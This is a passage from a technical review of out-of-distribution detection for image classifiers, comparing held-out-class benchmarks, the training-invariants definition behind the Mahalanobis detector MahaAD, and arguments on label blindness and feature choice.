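Cars are probably hard to detect because trucks remain in the training set. The classifier never has to tell cars from trucks during training, so it can label anything with wheels and a windscreen "truck" without making a training error. It then confidently labels cars as trucks too. This is an interpretation, since Ahmed and Courville don't explain the figure, but they describe the same mechanism with an invented example. If the training data contain only one kind of furry animal, a classifier need only learn the texture of fur to recognize it, and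 will then fail to flag any other furry animal as new, whatever its shape.

The explanation can't be complete, though. The similarity between cars and trucks is the same whichever class is held out, yet held-out trucks score 27.17%, almost twice as much as held-out cars. Perhaps trucks have parts not found on any car, while most car parts are also found on trucks.

### Hounds, snakes and spiders

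Most of the applications involve much finer distinctions than deer versus airplanes, so Ahmed and Courville took five groups of related ImageNet classes and again held out one class at a time. Each class has about 1,300 training images and 50 test images. Chance performance depends on the number of classes in the group.

| Group | Classes | Chance | Average precision with MSP | Accuracy on the remaining classes |
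|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog (hounds) | 12 | 8.33% | 23.92% | 85.09% |
| Car | 10 | 10.00% | 21.54% | 77.17% |
| Snake | 9 | 11.11% | 18.62% | 69.74% |
| Spider | 6 | 16.67% | 21.20% | 68.40% |
| Fungus | 6 | 16.67% | 42.56% | 88.23% |

The spider result is barely better than chance. With *Argiope aurantia* held out, average precision was 12.97%, which is below chance, so the classifier tended to assign higher confidence to that species than to the five it was trained on.

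Part of the problem is probably that the classifier misclassified almost a third of the familiar spiders. MSP tends to be low for misclassified images, so these spiders rank high as suspected OOD images and move the new species down the ranking. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, measured this effect on 56 ImageNet classifiers. MSP separated OOD images from correctly classified familiar images with an AUROC of 0.907, but from misclassified familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.677. A hold-out test that uses MSP therefore partly measures how accurately the classifier classifies images from its own classes.

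### Does a more accurate classifier notice more?

If so, training a better classifier may be an easy way to improve detection, but the evidence is mixed. The five ImageNet groups fit this idea. Dividing average precision by its chance level gives 2.9 for dogs, 2.6 for fungi, 2.2 for cars, 1.7 for snakes and 1.3 for spiders, which is nearly the order of their accuracies. Five groups of different things are not much evidence, however, and the CIFAR-10 runs don't fit at all. The classifiers trained without deer and without automobiles are almost equally accurate, but their average precisions are 49% and 14%. Ahmed and Courville state that accuracy and detection were uncorrelated across their held-out classes.

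Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) reached the opposite conclusion in *Open-Set Recognition*. They trained three methods on digits, house numbers, CIFAR images and TinyImageNet, leaving some classes out each time, and found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy and AUROC. But this correlation pools very different datasets, so it probably overstates the benefit of improving any one classifier. For example, handwritten digits are easy to classify, and a new digit may be easy to spot for unrelated reasons.

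Their better evidence comes from comparisons within a single dataset. On TinyImageNet, with 20 training classes and 180 unseen ones, longer training, stronger image augmentation and a few other standard improvements raised accuracy from 64.3% to 84.2% and AUROC from 0.696 to 0.830. On ImageNet, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC across many kinds of network was 0.88 for unseen classes close in meaning to the training classes and 0.63 for distant ones. Within a single family of networks, the correlation was almost perfect.

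The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Vaze and colleagues compare more and less accurate classifiers on the same new classes, while the classifiers in the CIFAR-10 table are equally accurate but tested on different new classes. Higher accuracy could make every new class easier to detect and still leave cars much harder to detect than deer.

Vaze and colleagues explain the link through calibration. A classifier is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right:

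$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid f(x) = p) = p$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the predicted label, $y$ the correct one, and $f(x)$ the probability the classifier gives its prediction. If the classifier is calibrated, 80% of the labels it gives with 80% confidence are correct. With unlimited data, the usual training loss is minimized only when the classifier is calibrated, so more accurate classifiers should on the whole be better calibrated, which makes low confidence a more reliable warning. But this calibration concerns only images of the known classes, so a classifier could be perfectly calibrated on the other nine classes and still call every car a truck with 99% confidence.

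Their other explanation is that the network's feature vectors for familiar images grow longer during training, while those for uncertain images stay short.

The softmax discards much of this information. Logits of 10 and 5 give the same probabilities as logits of 6 and 1, because the softmax depends only on the difference between logits. Vaze and colleagues therefore score images by the largest logit, which is 10 in the first case and 6 in the second. With this score and better training, a plain classifier matched or beat the specialised methods of the time on most of their benchmarks.

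Ahmed and Courville tried to improve detection by changing what the classifier learns. They gave it a second task, predicting how far an image had been rotated, and minimised a combined loss:

$$\ell_{\text{combined}} = \ell_{\text{primary}} + \lambda\,\ell_{\text{auxiliary}}$$

The primary loss trains the network to classify the object, the auxiliary loss trains it to predict the rotation, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The extra task was meant to push the network towards whole objects and away from texture. Mean average precision on CIFAR-10 rose from 34.92% to 40.22%, and accuracy from 96.03% to 96.83%. The gain was largest with cats held out, from 38% to 53%, while automobiles reached only 17%. Gains on the ImageNet groups were under two points.

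They also tried hiding a random square near the centre of each training image. Accuracy rose to 96.27%, but average precision fell to 34.41%. They take this as a warning that a classifier can improve on its test set while learning less about objects. The warning is reasonable, but the half-point drop is within the variation between their trials, so the experiment shows only that detection did not improve.

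Later results are mixed on whether more accurate classifiers are better at detecting unfamiliar images. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (2024) finds that the link appears to hold for classifiers that match images to words, but finds no clear link for object detectors. In *Out-of-distribution detection algorithms for robust insect classification* (2023), a more accurate insect classifier was no better at rejecting pictures of other things when the score was the energy of its logits. Wang, Vaze and colleagues report a positive relation on small datasets and an inverse one on large datasets.

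Krumpl and colleagues ran the most controlled comparison, with one architecture, one training set, 21 detectors and eight OOD test sets. Detection improved with model accuracy up to about 76%, the accuracy of the standard model, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that, the correlation was −0.08, close to zero. They think earlier papers disagreed because each looked at only part of this range. Their test sets include digits and clothing as well as new ImageNet classes, but the pattern was similar for near and far sets.

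One result from Wang and colleagues suggests that the kind of OOD test matters too. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with Mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels. Accuracy rose slightly, from 95.5% to 95.8%. With the largest-logit score, the average AUROC fell from 0.944 to 0.866 against other datasets but rose from 0.903 to about 0.907 on held-out classes. Wang and colleagues say that Mixup hurts both tasks, but by these averages it hurt only the detection of other datasets. A researcher who tested only on other datasets would have rejected Mixup, even if the goal was to detect new classes.

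Improving a poor classifier will therefore probably help it detect new classes, but gaining the last few points of accuracy may not help as much.

### Who draws the boundary?

The main objection to defining out-of-distribution detection by new classes is that class boundaries are human conventions, which may not be possible to infer from the training images. Vaze and colleagues make this point, although they favour semantic tests. For example, a classifier trained on pictures of Labradors and British Shorthair cats might meet a poodle and a hairless Sphynx cat. Both animals are new if the classes are breeds, but neither is if the classes are "dog" and "cat", even though the training images are the same in both cases.

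CIFAR-10 has this problem as well. If its makers had used a single "road vehicle" class, a car would be in-distribution even if all the training examples were trucks, and the near-chance score for automobiles would be correct. Vaze and colleagues call benchmarks with few or abstract classes "ill-posed", because many features could separate the training classes, including meaningless low-level ones. Wang and colleagues also consider CIFAR poorly suited to defining semantic shift. These objections count directly against Ahmed and Courville's default test.

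The reply is that the task supplies the convention. A naturalist who wants to catalogue species has already decided that a new species counts as new, and a pet door meant to admit any dog should not reject a poodle. This is what Ahmed and Courville mean by context, and it seems to succeed as a reply about the definition, because a convention can be right or wrong once people have a purpose for it.

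But this doesn't explain how a detector could learn the convention. An ordinary classifier's class labels are arbitrary numbers, so it can learn about the naturalist's purpose only from the examples.

Training on more classes of the same kind makes it clearer what distinguishes them. Vaze and colleagues propose training on 100 species from a collection of bird photographs and testing on the other 100. With 100 training species, there is little doubt that the classes differ by species. They rank the unseen species by how many labelled attributes, such as bill shape and breast colour, each shares with a training species. The largest-logit score reached an AUROC of 0.883 on the easier species, which share fewer attributes, and 0.793 on the harder ones, which share more.

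Class boundaries can be odd even when the labels are fine-grained. In the car collection that Vaze and colleagues use, some of the hard "new" classes have the same make, model and body type as a training class and differ only in year. That difference might matter to a dealer but not for traffic monitoring. Vaze and colleagues concede that the difficulty levels are hardest to define for this collection, because the class names don't always reflect how similar the cars look.

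Another approach is to give a vision-language classifier so many class names that no object falls outside the list. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* tested longer lists on ImageNet, and both accuracy and the detection of unknown objects got worse. Someone still has to choose which classes to list, and that choice sets the boundary between known and unknown objects.

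## New classes and unlabelled training sets: the case from training invariants

A naturalist can use their purpose to decide which animals count as new, but unlabelled images don't come with a purpose. Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila argue in *Data Invariants to Understand Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* that a set of such images can still define what is out-of-distribution (OOD). They count an image as OOD when it breaks a training invariant, a property that all the training images share. A new class can therefore be OOD for one training set and in-distribution for another, depending on how varied the training images are.

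### Pentagons and rare dogs

Their thought experiment uses white shapes on a black background. In one training set, every image shows a pentagon at the same angle, and then a pentagon appears at a different angle. If the task is to name shapes, the rotation doesn't matter, because "pentagon" is still the right label. But without labels, there is no reason to think that the number of sides matters and the angle doesn't. Both were constant throughout training, so Doorenbos and colleagues count the rotated pentagon as OOD.

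In another training set, the shapes vary but all have the same orientation, colour and position. A classifier trained on these shapes has no correct label for a pentagon, which it has never seen, so the new-class definition counts the pentagon as OOD. Doorenbos and colleagues count it as in-distribution, because the number of sides varied in the training set.

Applying this argument requires first choosing a list of features, such as sides, angle and colour, and then checking which of them stay constant. Doorenbos and colleagues agree with Ahmed and Courville that OOD detection needs a context, and they assume that a set of general-purpose features provides one.

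They considered a simpler criterion for unlabelled images, which is to flag whatever falls in a low-density region of the training data. They objected that this would flag rare but ordinary images. In a collection of dog photographs, the Norwegian Lundehund, a rare breed, would probably lie in a low-density region, while German Shepherds would lie in a dense one. But both are dogs, and the number of photographs of each breed mostly reflects how common it is. This objection differs from the one about house numbers, which was that strange images got a high density. Here, even a perfect density model would assign a low density to a normal image.

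### From invariants to a distance

Each image enters the definition as a feature vector $\mathbf{f}$, a list of numbers that describe it. An invariant is a function $g$ that equals zero for all $N$ training images but not for every possible input:

$$g(\mathbf{f}_i) = 0 \quad \text{for all } i = 1, \dots, N$$

For the pentagons, "number of sides minus 5" and "angle minus 270 degrees" are both invariants. Given invariants $g_1, \dots, g_K$, a test image is OOD if any of them is nonzero.

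The gradient of each $g_k$ must also be nonzero at the training points, because otherwise a function that equals zero everywhere would qualify as an invariant. The gradients of different invariants must be at right angles to each other, so that the same regularity doesn't count twice.

Real images are noisy, so hardly any useful function is exactly constant. *Data Invariants* therefore looks for soft invariants, which stay as close to zero as possible:

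$$\min_{g_k} \frac{1}{N}\sum_i g_k(\mathbf{f}_i)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\nabla g_k(\mathbf{f}_i)\|_2 = 1 \ \text{ for all } i$$

The gradients must again be at right angles. Fixing their length at 1 blocks an easy cheat, which would be to multiply any function by a tiny number and call the result nearly constant. The remaining training error of each soft invariant is

$$e_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i g_k(\mathbf{f}_i)^2$$

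and the score of a test image compares its errors with the training errors:

$$s^2(\mathbf{f}) = \sum_k \frac{g_k(\mathbf{f})^2}{e_k}$$

On average, each invariant adds exactly 1 to the score of a training image. A modest violation adds a lot if the invariant is tight (small $e_k$) and little if it is weak (large $e_k$). One can therefore use as many invariants as there are features, without having to decide how many to keep.

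The problem has an exact solution if the invariants are affine, $g_k(\mathbf{f}) = \mathbf{a}_k^\top \mathbf{f} + b_k$ with $\mathbf{a}_k$ of length 1. The best $b_k$ makes the average of $g_k$ zero over the training set, so $g_k(\mathbf{f}) = \mathbf{a}_k^\top(\mathbf{f} - \boldsymbol{\mu})$, where $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the mean training vector. Then $e_k$ is the variance of the training data in the direction $\mathbf{a}_k$, and the best first invariant is the direction with the least variance. Each later invariant is the direction with the least variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. These directions are the principal components of the training data, ordered from least variance to most. Most uses of principal component analysis keep the directions with the most variance and discard these.

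If $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}$ is the covariance matrix of the training features, then $\mathbf{a}_k$ and $e_k$ are its eigenvectors and eigenvalues, and the score becomes

$$s^2(\mathbf{f}) = \sum_k \frac{\left(\mathbf{a}_k^\top(\mathbf{f} - \boldsymbol{\mu})\right)^2}{e_k} = (\mathbf{f} - \boldsymbol{\mu})^\top \boldsymbol{\Sigma}^{-1} (\mathbf{f} - \boldsymbol{\mu})$$

This is the square of the Mahalanobis distance, the distance from the training mean with each direction scaled by how much the training data vary along it.

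A detector based on this distance already existed. *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (Rippel, Mertens and Merhof, 2020) used it to find defects in manufactured objects. They took a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs and, without training it further, averaged each of its feature maps over the image. They then computed the mean and covariance of these averages on defect-free images and used the Mahalanobis distance as the anomaly score. This score reached an AUROC of 0.967 on their best layer, compared with 0.829 for the plain distance from the mean. Doorenbos and colleagues call this detector MahaAD, and their version adds up the distances from several layers.

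Rippel and colleagues didn't think in terms of invariants, however. They described their detector as a Gaussian density model, and for a Gaussian

$$\log p(\mathbf{f}) = -\tfrac{1}{2}s^2(\mathbf{f}) + \text{constant}$$

So the images with the highest scores are exactly those with the lowest Gaussian density. The invariant reading does not assume that the features are Gaussian, but it ranks images in the same order as the criterion that the Lundehund example was meant to discredit.

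The soft version again penalises rarity, as it did with the Lundehund. In an invented example, common dogs have a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.04 on some feature, and Lundehunds have a mean of about 2 and the same variance. If half the training dogs are Lundehunds, the overall mean is 1 and the variance is 1.04, so a typical Lundehund scores $1/1.04$, or about 0.96. If only one training dog in a hundred is a Lundehund, the mean is 0.02, the variance is about 0.08, and the score rises to about 49, even though the breed is still in the training set. Under the strict definition, a single Lundehund would be enough to show that the feature isn't constant.

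In *Transfer-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection*, Deecke, Ruff and colleagues (2021) also use a rare dog breed to explain why a detector should accept uncommon normal cases. They trained detectors on ships plus a shrinking share of trucks. As trucks became rarer, a detector whose pretrained weights could change freely stopped recognising them as normal much sooner than one trained to stay close to those weights. Staying close to the pretrained weights helps with rarity, but it is a different method, and they didn't test the Mahalanobis distance.

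### A new class that stops counting as new

The next example, also invented, uses two features, one for the kind of object and one for the style of the picture, such as photograph or drawing. When the training set has a single class, the object feature has a variance of 0.04. A new class lies 2 units from the mean, so its object feature contributes $2^2/0.04 = 100$ to the score.

Now suppose the training set has nine varied classes, and the variance of the object feature is 4. If the new class is still 2 units from the mean, it contributes $2^2/4 = 1$, the same as an average training image. The style feature has a variance of 0.01 in both training sets because every image is a photograph, so a drawing that deviates by 0.5 contributes $0.5^2/0.01 = 25$ in either case.

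| Test image | Score after training on one class | Score after training on nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| New class, usual style | 100 | 1 |
| Known class, new style | 25 | 25 |

The scores depend only on the feature that changed. With one training class, an image of a new class scores as stranger than a drawing of the known class. With nine training classes, the new class looks completely ordinary and the detector flags the drawing of a known class instead, whereas the new-class definition requires it to flag the new class and accept the drawing.

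Variety in the training set also has a different effect here than in the labelled bird tests of Vaze and colleagues. Without labels, a hundred species mostly show that species varies, rather than making the class boundary clearer.

### Seventy-three tests

*Data Invariants* compares MahaAD with nine other unsupervised detectors, each of which was among the best on at least one kind of test. The 73 tests fall into five tasks. Thirty train on one CIFAR-10 class or one group of related CIFAR-100 classes and treat the others as OOD, fifteen involve factory defects, seven involve medical scans, one tests CIFAR-10 against SVHN's house numbers, and twenty involve changes of picture style. All the detectors in the table below start from the same network trained on ImageNet.

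| Detector | One class or group against the rest | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | Mean over the five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MahaAD | 0.924 | 0.943 | 0.865 |
| MSCL | 0.963 | 0.883 | 0.841 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.912 | 0.574 | 0.775 |
| CFlow | 0.750 | 0.066 | 0.616 |

MSCL fine-tunes the network on the training images. The nearest-neighbour method measures the average distance to the two closest training images, and CFlow fits a flow model to the features. CFlow was the best detector on factory defects, but it ranked images of house numbers as more normal than CIFAR-10 photographs almost every time. MahaAD rarely came first, but it never did much worse than the others. It was also fast, processing CIFAR-10 in about 90 seconds.

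MahaAD's lead over MSCL depends on how the scores are averaged. The mean over tasks gives the single SVHN test as much weight as thirty one-class tests. Averaged over all 73 tests, the two detectors' scores are nearly equal, at 0.868 and 0.861. *Learning Non-Linear Invariants for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila, 2024) later compared them using a smaller network and tuned settings, and MSCL led by 0.851 to 0.824 on the mean over tasks. MahaAD is a very good simple detector, but these results don't show that it is the best.

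A more direct test of the theory is whether OOD images stand out in the directions where training images hardly vary. In four of the experiments, Doorenbos and colleagues computed the Mahalanobis score from only some of the principal components. When they started with the components of highest variance, the AUROC rose slowly and levelled off only once the components covered more than 80% of the variance. When they started with those of lowest variance, it levelled off after as little as 3%.

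The second figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because 3% of the variance may well include a large share of all the components. Each low-variance component accounts for little of the variance by definition, while a single high-variance component sometimes accounts for almost 40%. Still, Rippel and colleagues had independently found that the low-variance components were the crucial ones for detecting defects, two years before anyone proposed defining OOD by invariants. This is probably the best evidence for the theory, because the finding doesn't depend on accepting the definition.

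### Adding classes

To test the prediction about varied training sets, Doorenbos and colleagues tested MahaAD, MSCL and the nearest-neighbour method on training sets with more and more CIFAR-10 classes but the same number of images. As the number of classes grew, all three methods got worse at detecting a held-out CIFAR-10 class and CIFAR-100 images. On SVHN and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, MahaAD held steady while the other two got worse.

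Figures collected by Deecke and colleagues indicate the size of the effect for nearest neighbours. With pretrained features, the method's average AUROC is 0.925 when one CIFAR-10 class is normal and the other nine are OOD, but drops to 0.717 when nine classes are normal and one is OOD.

Doorenbos and colleagues call MahaAD's behaviour reasonable and consistent, and they find the other detectors' results "hard to justify". That judgement is fair for the digits, because all the definitions count them as OOD. A detector is faulty if it stops recognising them as OOD because its training set gained a few more kinds of animal.

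The argument about held-out classes is circular, though. Under the definition, a new class should become less OOD as the number of training classes grows, and the charts show lower AUROCs. But the charts also fit the new-class definition, under which the missing class is just as OOD as before and the detectors have become worse at finding it. A drop in AUROC therefore cannot show whether the detector or the test was wrong.

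### One against nine, or nine against one?

Doorenbos and colleagues used this definition to choose their tests. They left out two common ones, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 and nine CIFAR-10 classes against the tenth. In both, the training set contains so many kinds of object that the kind of object isn't an invariant, so they think an unsupervised detector has no basis for rejecting a new kind. They kept the tests that train on one class and treat the rest as OOD, because the class is constant in their training sets.

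Ahmed and Courville recommend the opposite, and they discourage testing one class against the rest for two reasons. First, CIFAR-10 is a dataset for telling many kinds of object apart, so using only one of its classes is odd. Second, when people do need a model of one class, the anomalies they care about are usually subtle variations of the same object rather than different objects, such as frogs among airplanes.

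Both sides can be right, because they describe different detectors. Ahmed and Courville consider a classifier with nine named classes, and those names determine that a tenth class is new. Doorenbos and colleagues consider a detector that has only unlabelled images. The complaint about subtle variations applies to unlabelled data, but it is a reason to add tests such as factory defects, which Doorenbos and colleagues did.

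Deecke and colleagues go further and call one-against-the-rest a "non-semantic" problem, which they say shallower features can solve. That seems too strong, because Glow's raw likelihood is hardly better than chance in this setting, so simple image statistics are not enough. But a network can do quite well without knowing much about objects. Deecke and colleagues list an AUROC of 0.860 for one that starts with no pretrained features and only learns to recognise how an image has been rotated or shifted.

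The distinction Doorenbos and colleagues draw between good and bad tests is also less sharp than it looks. Their one-against-the-rest tests include the twenty groups of CIFAR-100, each containing five classes. One group of vehicles includes buses and trains, and another includes streetcars and tractors. A detector trained on the first group has to reject a streetcar, but the training vehicles vary so much that it is hard to say which invariant a streetcar would violate.

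The results partly fit the theory. With a stronger network, MahaAD averaged 0.946 over the twenty groups. It scored lowest, about 0.89, on reptiles and on a group of invertebrates that includes crabs, snails and worms, and highest, 0.980, on household furniture. Animals as different as crabs and worms presumably share fewer visual features. But chairs and wardrobes don't look much alike either, and nobody measured how varied the groups are. The definition doesn't specify how varied a training set must be before a new class stops counting as OOD.

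It is also possible to detect the tenth class without labels for the other nine. Deecke and colleagues began with a network pretrained on ImageNet and trained it to separate the nine normal classes, pooled together, from CIFAR-100 images, which served as stand-in anomalies. To keep the network from forgetting what it had learned on ImageNet, they added a penalty to the loss:

$$\Omega(\theta) = \alpha\,\|\theta - \theta_0\|^2$$

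Here $\theta_0$ is the pretrained weights, $\theta$ the current weights, and $\alpha$ the strength of the penalty. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.951 and an average precision of 74.6% on the held-out class, compared with an average of about 40% for Ahmed and Courville's best labelled classifiers. In the easier test, one class against nine, its AUROC was 0.991.

This shows that a held-out class can be detected even when the training set is unlabelled. But the detector had help from its pretrained weights, which already reflected what sets many of the same kinds of object apart, because ImageNet contains labelled examples of them, including dogs and trucks. It also learned from the CIFAR-100 images, used as stand-in anomalies, to treat a different kind of object as anomalous. When Deecke and colleagues used house numbers as the stand-ins instead, the AUROC for one class against the rest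 fell from 0.991 to 0.798. A defender of invariants could fairly reply that the choice of stand-ins supplied the context that the training images lacked.

### Features come from somewhere

The same reply can be made against MahaAD, whose features also come from ImageNet. The network learned them by sorting photographs into a thousand classes that people had chosen, so a direction in feature space tends to reflect differences that matter for those classes. MahaAD can detect that "being a dog" is constant across a training set only because people once labelled dogs for the network, so the method still depends on labels through its features, even though the definition does not use them.

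Doorenbos and colleagues concede that performance depends on the feature extractor, but they found that ImageNet features worked even for medical images. In their 2024 experiments on one class against the rest, they tried a newer detector with five pretrained networks. The AUROC was 0.878 with the least accurate ImageNet classifier and 0.944 with the most accurate, while the three in between all reached 0.933. Features that work better for human categories also seem to work better for this kind of OOD detection, as one would expect if the features contribute much of the meaning.

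Features learned from the training images instead may not capture the training set's invariants. If all the training images are red, colour is an invariant, and the detector needs it to detect a blue image. But a network trained only on those images gains nothing from representing colour and may stop doing so. Rippel and colleagues suggested a similar explanation for why detectors trained from scratch on normal images often do poorly.

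Deecke and colleagues tested detectors on photographs of a robot arm holding an object, with a red cone as the normal case. One detector started from pretrained weights and then trained on red cones alone. Its AUROC for detecting blue cones was 0.117, which means that it usually ranked the blue cone as more normal than the red one. A similar detector that also trained on objects in other colours (though not blue) as stand-in anomalies scored a perfect 1.

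In the experiment just described, a blue cone is an anomaly. In Deecke and colleagues' next experiment, colour is irrelevant, and the detector has to tell cones from cubes in any colour. The normal images are again only red cones at first, and then more colours are added step by step. Under the invariant definition, a blue cone is OOD as long as all the training cones are red, whatever the designer intended. If the designer wants the detector to ignore colour, the training set should include cones of several colours, which don't need to be labelled.

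However, it works only if the features record colour. If the features for the pentagons had included sides and colour but not angle, the rotated pentagon would have broken no invariant. The definition's answer therefore depends on the features people choose as well as on the images.

### Invariants that aren't straight

Affine functions are a narrow family, and the 2024 paper tries to do without them. Suppose the training points lie on a circle around the origin. Their distance from the origin is constant, but their coordinate along any straight direction varies, so the Mahalanobis distance can't capture this invariant. It gives the centre of the circle a score of 0, the most normal score possible, though no training point is near it.

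Doorenbos and colleagues replaced the affine functions with a neural network and trained its first $K$ outputs to be as close to zero as possible on the training features. An ordinary network would learn to output zero for everything. They prevented this by building a network that preserves volume, so that squeezing the data in one direction must stretch it in another. It alternates two kinds of layer. One rotates the vector and shifts it. The other splits the vector into two parts and moves one part by an amount that depends on the other:

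$$(\mathbf{x}_a, \mathbf{x}_b) \mapsto (\mathbf{x}_a + t(\mathbf{x}_b),\ \mathbf{x}_b)$$

The function $t$ is a small neural network and can be as curved as necessary. Neither layer changes volumes, and both are easy to reverse. Training also uses this reversibility by setting the $K$ outputs to zero, running the network backwards, and penalising any difference from the original features. If the $K$ outputs really are constant, zeroing them loses nothing.

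On the 73 tests, the mean AUROC over tasks was 0.865 with affine invariants, 0.872 with non-linear ones, and 0.879 when Doorenbos and colleagues added a nearest-neighbour score, which reached 0.862 alone. The gains are small for a much more complicated method. On six tables of ordinary measurements, such as thyroid tests and network traffic, the gain over the Mahalanobis distance was much larger, from 0.829 to 0.935, although nearest neighbours already reached 0.914. Doorenbos and colleagues infer that the invariants in deep features are already partly linear, which seems right.

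Deep features are not perfectly suited to the Mahalanobis distance either. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) examines the version for labelled data, which assumes one mean per class and a single covariance for all classes. It finds that features often fit this assumption poorly and that scaling every feature vector to length 1 consistently improves detection. The 2024 detector also scales its final-layer features to length 1.

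Non-linear invariants also raise a difficulty for the definition itself. Suppose that one feature has the value −2 for every dog and +2 for every car, and that a training set has equal numbers of both. The mean is 0 and the variance is 4. A bicycle at 0 gets a Mahalanobis score of 0, so it looks more normal than any dog or car. But the function

$$g(f) = |f| - 2$$

is zero for every training image, and its gradient has length 1 at each of them, as the definition requires. For the bicycle it equals −2. By this invariant, the bicycle is OOD, even though the training set has two classes.

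With nine training classes, membership in one of the nine is also constant over the training set, so a flexible enough function can represent it as an invariant, which a tenth class would break. The claim that class stops being an invariant once the classes vary is therefore true only for simple functions of the features. The pixel-statistics definition has a similar problem, because its answer depends on which statistics are included.

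One could defend the restriction to simple functions. Without it, "is one of the images in the training set" would also be an invariant, and every new photograph would be OOD. Preferring simple regularities is a sensible limit. When Doorenbos and colleagues repeated the experiment with more training classes in the 2024 paper, the non-linear detector also got worse at detecting new classes. So the network apparently didn't learn the rule "one of these nine". But this result comes from one network and its training, and a more flexible network might learn the rule.

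### When the features miss the label

Later work on unlabelled detection takes the other side. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, define OOD by new classes and prove that detectors trained without labels must sometimes fail. They suppose that an image has two independent parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The network learns a substitute task that depends only on $x_1$, such as recognising two altered copies of the same photograph, while the labels that define the classes depend only on $x_2$. If training compresses the image into a representation $z$ that keeps only what the substitute task needs, then

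$$I(x_2; z) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The representation reveals nothing about the labels, so no score computed from it can tell a new class from a known one. Yang, Yu and Desell call this label blindness. They also prove that choosing different classes for the training set doesn't help, because selecting images by $x_2$ provides no information about $x_1$.

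Real features are rarely completely independent of the labels, so the paper uses Fano's inequality, which gives a minimum error rate for guessing a label from limited information. With ten equally common labels and no information, the error rate is at least 90%, the same as for random guessing. The minimum falls as the information increases, but guesses based on very little information are still too unreliable to use.

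Standard tests can hide the problem, because images from another dataset usually differ in $x_1$ as well. Yang, Yu and Desell therefore propose Adjacent OOD detection, which randomly divides the classes of one dataset into known and new. They report that existing methods without labels fail under the conditions their theory describes. Their test is close to the nine-against-one test that Doorenbos and colleagues left out. Yang, Yu and Desell would consider a low AUROC on such a test a safety problem, while Doorenbos and colleagues would consider it the correct result for a detector whose training classes are varied.

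One of Yang, Yu and Desell's own examples is harder to reconcile with the invariant view. They trained a network without labels on photographs of faces and wanted to detect new facial expressions, but the network made little use of the mouth and eyebrows. If the training faces had various expressions, Doorenbos and colleagues could say that a new expression breaks no invariant. But if every training face were smiling, the smile would be constant, and by the reasoning of the pentagon example a frowning face should be OOD. If the network's features contain no information about expressions, however, no function of them can change when the smile disappears. The formal definition then counts the frowning face as in-distribution, even though people can see the difference in the photographs.

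## A dog shown to a classifier of airplanes, cats and trucks

Training a network on labels doesn't guarantee that it will learn features that distinguish a new class from the old ones. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network of modest size, on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks). It correctly classified about 95% of test images from those classes. They then tested it on dogs, which are out-of-distribution (OOD) under the new-class definition because none of the three labels is correct for them. The detector separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, where chance is 0.5.

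Their detector used the labelled version of the Mahalanobis distance, with a mean $\boldsymbol{\mu}_c$ for each class and a shared covariance $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}$. The score of an image with features $\mathbf{f}$ is its distance from the nearest class mean:

$$S(x) = \min_c\, (\mathbf{f} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_c)^\top \boldsymbol{\Sigma}^{-1} (\mathbf{f} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_c)$$

The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. A network can tell cats from airplanes and trucks by their fur, legs or eyes, and dogs have all of these. Nothing in training favours features that separate cats from dogs. Ahmed and Courville had imagined the same failure in a classifier that learns the texture of fur and then accepts every furry animal.

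However, a classifier can confidently label a dog that resembles none of its training classes. Li and colleagues also trained a small network on only cars and trucks, and it labelled dogs "truck" with nearly the same confidence as real trucks.

### Distance and uncertainty

Li and colleagues conclude that detectors built on classifiers measure the wrong things. A feature-based score measures how far an image's features are from the training features, and a logit-based score, such as MSP, measures how unsure the classifier is about which training label to assign. Neither score measures whether the image comes from a different distribution.

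Many ordinary ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, such as a dog on a sofa, so high uncertainty about the label is reasonable. Li and colleagues found that such photographs got much higher uncertainty scores than other in-distribution (ID) images. Logit-based scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from new classes, with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The opposite mistake, treating out-of-distribution images as ID, was also common, and all the logit-based scores performed at about chance on photographs of striped textures.

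To measure how often OOD images are mistaken for ID, they set each threshold so that 95% of ImageNet test images were accepted as ID. MSP then also accepted an average of 66.5% of the OOD images across 14 networks and three OOD sets. The largest network, which was trained on a huge collection of internet images, still accepted between 45% and 56%, depending on the set.

One of their text experiments is less convincing. They used BART, a language model trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At the same kind of threshold, MSP accepted about 96% of the sentence pairs in SNLI, a dataset built from image captions. But SNLI has the same three labels as the training data, so under the new-class definition its pairs are in-distribution and accepting them is correct.

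Li and colleagues tried to find out how much of the error in feature-based scores a better score could remove. They trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on labelled ID and OOD features from four ImageNet-trained networks. No real detector has such examples. The oracle still couldn't fully separate the harder OOD sets from ImageNet, and they call the remaining error irreducible.

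That word is too strong because the oracle was limited to a linear boundary. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, and a probe with one hidden layer did slightly better than a linear one on all eight of their OOD sets.

Much of the error arose instead because the Mahalanobis distance counted many feature directions that didn't matter, along with those that separated ID from OOD images. Li and colleagues computed the principal components of the ID and OOD features together and kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the distance its best AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers (networks that process an image as a sequence of patches), it closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle.

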